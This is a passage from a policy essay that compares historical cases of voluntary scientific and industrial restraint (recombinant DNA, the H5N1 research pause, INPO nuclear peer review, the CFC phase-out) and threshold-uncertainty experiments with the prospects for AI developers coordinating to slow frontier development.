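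- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

The scientists asked colleagues only to think carefully before doing other work with animal DNA. They admitted that they were judging a potential risk, since there was almost no experimental data on the hazards.

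The warning reached other laboratories quickly because the field was small. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how Daniel Nathans, a member of the committee, previewed the recommendations at a workshop in Ghent in May 1974, where the audience generally agreed. David Baltimore did the same at Cold Spring Harbor a few days later. Scientists at these meetings learned about the danger and also saw that their colleagues were concerned about it.

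Any laboratory that had mastered the technique could have broken the moratorium and might have made a famous discovery first. Berg and colleagues knew of several groups planning new experiments. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how Francis Black of Yale argued at an earlier conference that people who hoped to control cancer should accept some risk. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists but states that everyone observed the moratorium.

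Scientists had several reasons to comply with the request. They gain from experiments mainly by publishing them, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the breach. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose laboratories had pioneered the method and who could most easily have raced ahead, were among the letter's 11 signatories. The request was narrow and had an end in sight, because the letter called for an international meeting early the next year. Researchers also feared that "a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", as Berg later wrote in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*. Commercial pressure was still weak, since Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the company that turned the technique into medicines, until 1976.

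Scientists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. This agreement ended the moratorium after about seven months, before anyone had shown that the experiments were safe.

The claim that everyone complied can be verified only for scientists whose work others could see. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend the Asilomar conference. The Soviet Union was secretly developing such weapons then, and its laboratories would not have published a breach.

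Time's *Doomsday* compares the moratorium with a failed attempt in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris published its results anyway, so the others soon gave up.

### The influenza pause of 2012

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, announced that he had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work. The US government had funded both teams, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. In December an American advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave the methods out of the two teams' papers.

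The next month 39 researchers, including each paper's lead author, agreed to a 60-day pause on any work that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they extended the pause by almost eight months. Three leading researchers then called for the work to resume, arguing that the conditions for it "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". In January 2013, a year after the pause began, the original 39 and one new signatory declared it over.

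These researchers held back together without accepting that their work was too dangerous. Fouchier had called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But when the group announced the pause, it defended the research as safe and important and gave the "intense public debate" as its reason for stopping. The pause therefore did not result from rivals coming to believe a finding of danger. The researchers shared an interest in keeping the public's and their funders' permission to work.

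The scientists would also have gained little by breaking the pause, because the two leading teams had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm, and any team that resumed early might have lost its government funding. The pause allowed time for discussion but didn't settle the argument. The US government suspended funding for experiments of this kind from October 2014 until December 2017, about three times as long as the scientists' own pause.

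### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Nine months later, the American companies that ran nuclear plants set up a joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they did so because they recognised that what any one operator did affected them all, a dependence reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

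The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a model for the oil industry. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes how its reviews worked at the time:

1. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection.
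2. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing its report.
3. INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.
4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

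The last step made the grades common knowledge among the people who could act on them, because each executive heard every grade and saw the others hear it. People at the wider conference learned only which plants had earned a 1. INPO also posted lessons from its inspections on a private website for the whole industry, without naming the plants inspected. Operators can now compare their own plants' data with the rest of the industry's between inspections, as Jeff Place of INPO explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

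INPO needed more than embarrassment to influence operators. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant shut in 1987, and in 1988 INPO helped get the company's leaders dismissed. Operators knew that the regulator could close a plant if peer pressure failed. INPO met the regulator four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

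Insurance added a regular financial incentive. Operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly and which charges less for sites with good INPO grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and by about 2010 none had tried. Insurance had not been enough to prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that operators already had insurance against harm to third parties at the time.

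American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Other things changed over those decades too, so INPO can't explain the whole increase. Ratings can also miss a serious fault. StoneTurn (2011), a consultancy, found that the federal regulator had put the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in its top category just before severe damage to the reactor was discovered.

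INPO asked nuclear plant operators for a much easier kind of restraint than AI developers would have to accept. A safer plant usually runs more and earns more, so each operator gained from its own care as well as from everyone else's. Most operators were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost no customers by helping one another. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* argued that competing oil companies would worry more than regulated utilities about competition law and trade secrets.

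### Ozone

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be harmful. But CFCs were profitable, and for the next decade the industry disputed the science while governments did little beyond restricting spray cans.

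British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont, which made CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on them in 1986. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, although scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole. In early March 1988 DuPont refused a request from American senators to stop production. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase CFCs out.

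The timing suggests that the evidence influenced DuPont, but by then the treaty also limited its competitors. The company had said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A producer with a head start on substitutes could gain from a ban on the old product. Scientific agreement made limits possible and later helped tighten them, and the prospect of substitutes made them affordable.

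Members of the treaty agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, to keep countries from staying outside and selling CFCs to everyone else. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) argues that a country will want to join if it expects others to join too and would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain by staying out.

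Suppose a country gains 2 by staying out of the Montreal Protocol but loses 0.5 for each member that refuses to trade with it. If the treaty has three members, the country still gains 0.5 by staying out. If it has five, the country loses 0.5 by staying out, so it joins. Each country's choice depends on how many others it expects to join, as in an assurance game. The negotiators reduced uncertainty about whether others would join by providing that the treaty would take effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it.

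Cheating on the CFC ban also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen when they should have been falling, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Several influences worked at once in all these cases, so we can't tell from history how much clear evidence contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg isolated one part of the question in a laboratory, with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15.

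Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but the pledges were not binding.

When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it, and in each of the other two a single student had broken a pledge. All ten groups reached it when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. When the threshold was uncertain instead, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the students proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but bought only about 77. Disaster was certain for nine of the ten groups, and the tenth still faced a 93% chance of it. Making the loss uncertain as well made little difference.

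Each student's incentives explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each. The tenth can buy 15 for €6 and get €0.75 back through the payment on each chip. Buying nothing would save €5.25 but lose €15, so the student buys.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each student, and the €0.05 payment brings the chip's value to €0.20 per student. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1, so no student gains by buying one, although it is worth €2 to the group of ten. Cheap chips alone can't take the group past 100, the point where the risk begins to fall.

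An extra chip is worth more to its buyer when the range of possible thresholds is narrower. If that range is *R* chips wide, the chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros, which covers its €1 cost only if *R* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). The results in the first and last rows below match those of the 2012 experiment and probably come from the same sessions.

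| Where the threshold lay | Groups of ten students that were certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10, and the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The students all had the same written rules, knew that disaster was possible and saw one another's pledges, so a lack of common knowledge about the danger can't explain why they failed when the range was wide. Vague evidence left each of them in a prisoner's dilemma, in which one person's sacrifice hardly changed the risk. The people who heard the loudspeaker in the experiment by Thomas and colleagues faced an easier problem, because each would profit from cooperating if their partner did too.

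Unlike these students, countries and companies can react to one another over time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six people ten rounds to pay into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of the money they had left. The researchers told some groups that the threshold was $120, and others that it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of the groups given the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

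Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold contributed at least $120, compared with three of the ten that received no warning. Only four groups did so after a warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156. Seven did after a warning that narrowed it to $108–$132, though with so few groups the difference could have been chance. Even with this late but more precise warning, only two of the ten groups that received it contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

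AI developers are probably worse off than these players, who at least knew the range the threshold fell in. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did particularly badly when they didn't know the odds either. A misalignment finding may persuade every developer that a disaster is possible, but it seldom shows how capable a model must be to make one likely. If the 2012 results apply to them, developers could still coordinate while disagreeing about how bad the disaster would be, but they would need to agree roughly on the level of capability at which it becomes likely.

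A larger disaster can make up for some vagueness. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, students facing a threshold between 100 and 200 would have had reason to buy enough chips if each stood to lose at least €95 instead of €15. If misaligned AI could kill billions of people, even vague evidence might therefore be enough. But a company's shareholders can't lose more than their investment, so they have less reason to hold back than the public would like. Executives who fear for their own lives may have more reason to do so.

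Jakub Pachocki's proposed perplexity limit is narrow enough to serve as a threshold, but it marks where he expects transformative capabilities, not where danger has been shown to start. Developers could still agree on a limit like his and penalize crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such penalties for climate change because they give countries a reason to comply wherever the natural threshold lies.

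### What AI developers share with these cases

| Case | Who had to hold back | Gain from breaking ranks | Could others see a breach? | How clear was the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories with the technique, few enough to meet at one conference | A scientific first | Yes, once the scientist published | Suspected but undemonstrated |
| H5N1 influenza | 39 researchers, with two leading teams | Small, since the leading teams had finished | Probably, through funders and journals | The researchers defended their work as safe |
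| Nuclear power | 26 operators in about 2010 | Lower costs for a while | Yes, through inspections on site | Three Mile Island had demonstrated it |
| Ozone | A few large producers and their governments | Sales of a cheap, useful product | Partly, through trade records and measurements of the air | Strong by 1988 |
| Frontier AI | About seven American companies and several Chinese ones | Possibly the lead in a very large market | Poorly, until a model goes on sale | Real incidents, but no known threshold |

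AI researchers resemble the molecular biologists of 1974 in some ways. Many know researchers at other companies, and employees of rival developers signed the same statement on slowing down in July 2026. But a biologist had to publish to benefit from a forbidden experiment, while an AI developer can benefit from an unreleased model by using it for its own research, where competitors can't see it. Embedded evaluators such as METR could watch for this, though METR is embedded at only some developers.

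The biologists and virologists also depended on public funders who could enforce a pause. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, who may prefer them to go faster. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could make Anthropic withdraw models, but no American regulator routinely inspects AI developers the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects nuclear power plants.

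INPO's closed meeting is the practice AI developers could most easily copy. INPO told every chief executive how every other company had done, whereas METR's 2026 report on four companies avoided comparing them. At a similar meeting, each developer would learn which rivals shared its faults without customers finding out. Discussing results from existing models also carries less risk under competition law than discussing future releases. But AI developers might use one another's bad grades to win customers, which utilities did not do. Lawyers could also demand the grades, as California has demanded other records from OpenAI.

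AI developers are less obviously harmed by one another's safety failures than nuclear operators were. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a competitor might gain customers from such an incident. No insurer appears to require frontier developers to join the Frontier Model Forum as a condition of cover.

Governments could use trade to enforce limits on AI, as they did with CFCs, by denying advanced chips or market access to developers that refused to take part. An inexpensive substitute is harder to find for AI than for CFCs, because keeping a model's reasoning readable may take far more computing power than letting it become unreadable. Scientists also can't measure AI misbehaviour the way they measure CFCs in the atmosphere.

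*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for AI disasters, treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI but concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe seem less clear for AI. The biologists of 1974 held back on weaker evidence than developers have now. However, they gave up particular experiments for a few months and had planned the meeting that would decide what came next. Anthropic has set a date in January to reconsider its delay, but it will make that decision alone.
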